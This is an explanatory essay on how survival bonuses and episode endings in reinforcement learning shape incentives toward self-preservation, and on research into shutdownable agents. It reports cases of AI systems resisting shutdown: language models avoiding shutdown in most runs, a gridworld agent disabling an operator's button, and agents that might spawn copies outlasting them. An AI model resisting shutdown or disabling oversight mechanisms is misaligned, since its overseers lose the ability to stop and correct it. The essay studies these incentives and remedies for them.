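Both walkers avoid falling and may look alike in ordinary training, but a reward for falling would distinguish them. If each could earn 50 points by falling immediately, the walker 100 steps from its goal should fall, while the one with the survival bonus should stay upright. Once the first walker has reached its goal, any reward for falling, however small, is enough to make it fall.

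The designer of a walking task wants the robot to walk, and staying up is a means to that end, but a survival bonus rewards staying up as if it were valuable in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often combine people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. The humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps is a simple example of what happens when the reward for the means is too large.

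Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue self-preservation because it is useful for so many goals. Turner (2022) formalizes this idea mathematically in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proving that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have a best policy that avoids deactivation because staying active keeps more options open.

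In a small example of this counting, an agent can shut down or move to one of three rooms, and it stays forever in the state it chooses. Each of the four states has a different reward, and the agent's best choice is the state with the highest reward. If shutdown is best under one reward function, swapping its reward with a room's gives a reward function under which that room is best. Each of the three rooms allows such a swap, so shutdown is best for only a quarter of the reward functions.

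This count allows the shutdown state to have any reward, whereas episodic programs normally fix it at zero. If the three rooms' rewards are drawn at random between −1 and 1 and shutdown gives zero, shutdown is best only when all three rewards are negative, which happens one time in eight. If the rewards are all positive, shutdown is never best, so with a fixed zero the sign of the rewards can matter more than the number of options.

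Turner's theorems about best policies don't describe what an agent learns. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that enters states it never saw in training, and treat all reward functions that fit its training as equally likely. The swapping argument then applies to the new states. If n of them are states the agent can keep returning to, and it discounts the future little enough, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of these reward functions.

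Thorstad (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026) rejects the assumption that all those reward functions are equally likely. He argues that agents learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He also objects to the broader argument that agents will pursue self-preservation because it serves many goals. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may favour shutting down.

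If agents carry general lessons from training into new situations, one that has spent millions of steps earning a survival bonus might learn to keep itself running, along with or instead of keeping its balance. Turner imagines a similar outcome, in which an agent learns to prioritise staying alive because doing so improved its performance in training. He offers it as an illustration and considers its details implausibly specific.

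The motive is hard to identify in experiments on language models. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

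The models had an unfinished task, so they may have been trying to complete it rather than to survive. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, which Thorstad also cites, three models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. They also complied when the researchers told them that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, so this result is evidence that the models originally resisted because the instructions were unclear.

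### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

An agent can earn many survival bonuses without wanting them. In PPO and similar algorithms, rewards change the policy network's weights, but the network usually doesn't receive the rewards as input. A humanoid could earn nearly every bonus through reflexes, such as stepping forward when its torso tips forward, without its network representing the bonus or the end of an episode.

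Training also can't favor one goal over another if the two are always achieved together. A humanoid that collects its bonus also keeps its torso at a healthy height, its head off the floor and its episode running. If the humanoid has learned any goal at all, that goal could be any of these. They would lead to different behavior only in new situations, for example if the designer changed the rule so that standing too tall ended the episode.

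Turner is the best-known defender of the view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, attributes to him the position that reward becomes the goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to future, more powerful agents. It also reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

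Whether a survival bonus amounts to self-preservation depends largely on what the agent computes when it acts. Some algorithms learn a model of the environment, use it to predict the rewards of different plans, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward. If such an agent has a survival bonus and its model correctly predicts that an unfamiliar hazard would end the episode, it will avoid the hazard the first time it meets it. This behaviour is much closer to pursuing survival than a set of balancing reflexes is. AIXI is the extreme case, since it maximises expected reward by definition.

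Language models are trained on text about rewards, shutdown and self-preserving machines before reinforcement learning begins. A robot's network starts with no such concepts, but a language model may already produce reasoning about its own survival, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher rewards. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, because it can't be inferred from whether the reward function includes a survival bonus.

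### An operator who stops the agent

Self-preservation matters most when a person wants to switch an agent off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, notes that if shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive and by causing it when that reward is negative.

Suppose a walker earns 1 point per step and has learned to stay upright indefinitely, so its value is 100 at γ = 0.99. It can enter a corridor where an operator stops it half the time, or take a route where nobody stops it. The learning target for entering the corridor depends on how the program records the stop.

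| How the program records the stop | Target if stopped | Target if not stopped | Average for the corridor | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Truncation, with bootstrapping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the stop counts as a termination, the walker learns to avoid the corridor, just as it learns to avoid a fall. If it counts as a truncation and the program bootstraps through it, being stopped doesn't lower the target, so the walker has no reason to prefer the other route. With a reward of −1 per step, recording the stop as a termination would make the walker seek out the operator, because its return would average −50.5 through the corridor and −100 by the other route.

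This conclusion is an inference from the learning rule. Pardo and colleagues recommended bootstrapping through endings that the task didn't cause, but they tested this on time limits, not on stops by an operator. Bootstrapping also removes only one incentive. A walker with a goal at the end of the corridor could still learn to hurry past the operator if its value estimates were wrong, and making a walker indifferent to being stopped gives it no incentive to repair a broken stop button.

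An interruption that doesn't end the episode needs a different remedy. In one gridworld in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), the agent earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. When a simulated operator touches a red button, the agent moves away from the blue cell under remote control, so each interrupted step leaves it 11 points worse off than a step in the blue cell. The agent can go to the red cell and disable the button. If the trip takes 20 steps, the agent scores higher by making it whenever that prevents more than 20 steps of interruption, and each trial lasts 1,000 steps.

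Orseau and Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under their definition, an agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, despite interruptions, the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning meets this definition as long as the agent gets enough chances to explore, because its target uses the best next action even when the operator forces a different one.

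For example, suppose walking through a corridor is worth 100 points and turning back is worth 40, and the operator forces the robot to turn back half the time. Q-learning still values the corridor at 100. Sarsa, a similar algorithm that uses the action the robot actually takes next, values it at 70 on average and may learn to avoid it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness, although a simple modification sometimes fixes it.

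Bootstrapping through a truncation keeps the operator's intervention out of the value estimate when the intervention ends the episode. Q-learning does the same when the agent continues under someone else's control, but it does not help if the program records a stop as a termination, because there is then no next action to evaluate.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that once a policy is fixed and in use, only its behavior matters, not how interventions were treated during training. An operator would still have to test whether the policy stops when interrupted.

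Thorstad adds that an agent can prefer to keep going and still stop on request. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An agent that cares about what people want could similarly treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. A walker trained only on a survival bonus and a forward reward has no such concern, because its reward doesn't depend on what the operator wants.

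### Training for indifference to episode length

A more ambitious approach trains the agent to have no preference about how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that agents should have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer collecting four coins to collecting two in a ten-step run, but would have no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step one. In practice, the agent would choose a length at random and then do as well as possible for that length.

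Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent won't accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely. Suppose that by default short and long runs are equally likely and score 10 and 20 points, for an average of 15. By interfering with its shutdown, the agent could make the long run 90 per cent likely, but the scores would drop to 9 and 19. The average would rise to 18, so an ordinary reward maximiser would interfere. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it would score a point less whether the run was short or long.

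Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training this behaviour. The agent plays the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. On the i-th attempt, a coin worth c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where m is the highest coin total possible for the length of run the agent chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. The power of λ lowers the reward for repeating a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run on its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again, and by 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply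 alternate and has to choose at random.

The formula would also cancel a survival bonus. If the agent's only coins came from surviving, at 1 point per step, m would equal the length of the run, and every run would earn a total of 1 before the adjustment for repetition.

The first experiments used a very simple learning method on a single grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended them to neural networks and many grids, and tested the agents on layouts they had not seen. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent chooses all episode lengths equally often, and usefulness, the share of available coins it collects for the length it chose. In newer results from their post *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained with PPO and A2C scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 for usefulness. Their usefulness was 11 and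 18 per cent higher than that of agents trained on the ordinary coin reward, possibly because random choices reduce overfitting.

The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written versions of such choices. Both scored almost perfectly on new tasks. A harder test consisted of 500 choices they had not practised, like the one between averages of 15 and 18.

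| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of cases where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice, but the models still interfered with a probability of 0.2 to 0.3. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming less likely to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. All these models chose from short written lists, which is very different from controlling a machine that someone is trying to switch off.

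Thorstad mainly objects that indifference to length can make an agent much less effective. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. An ordinary agent delays its shutdown and always collects 4, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score in both cases, because the measure compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that his agents can be useful in that sense too, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

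The objection is even more serious for a walking robot. If a fall and an operator's stop both end the episode, an agent with no preference about episode length has no reason to stay on its feet. The designer would have to treat the two separately, for example by letting the episode continue after a fall with little or no reward, so that only the operator could change its length. The robot could then learn to avoid falls without learning to avoid being stopped by the operator. The reported experiments on neutrality have not tried this on a simulated walker; they have used only coin grids and written choices.

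An agent might also create other agents that outlast it. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers concedes that indifference to length doesn't guarantee that it won't. But they argue that an exact copy would share the original's indifference, and that the original would have no reason to go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. They also expect indifference to be easier to train than good values in general, because a program can measure the length of a run directly, but they haven't yet compared the two.
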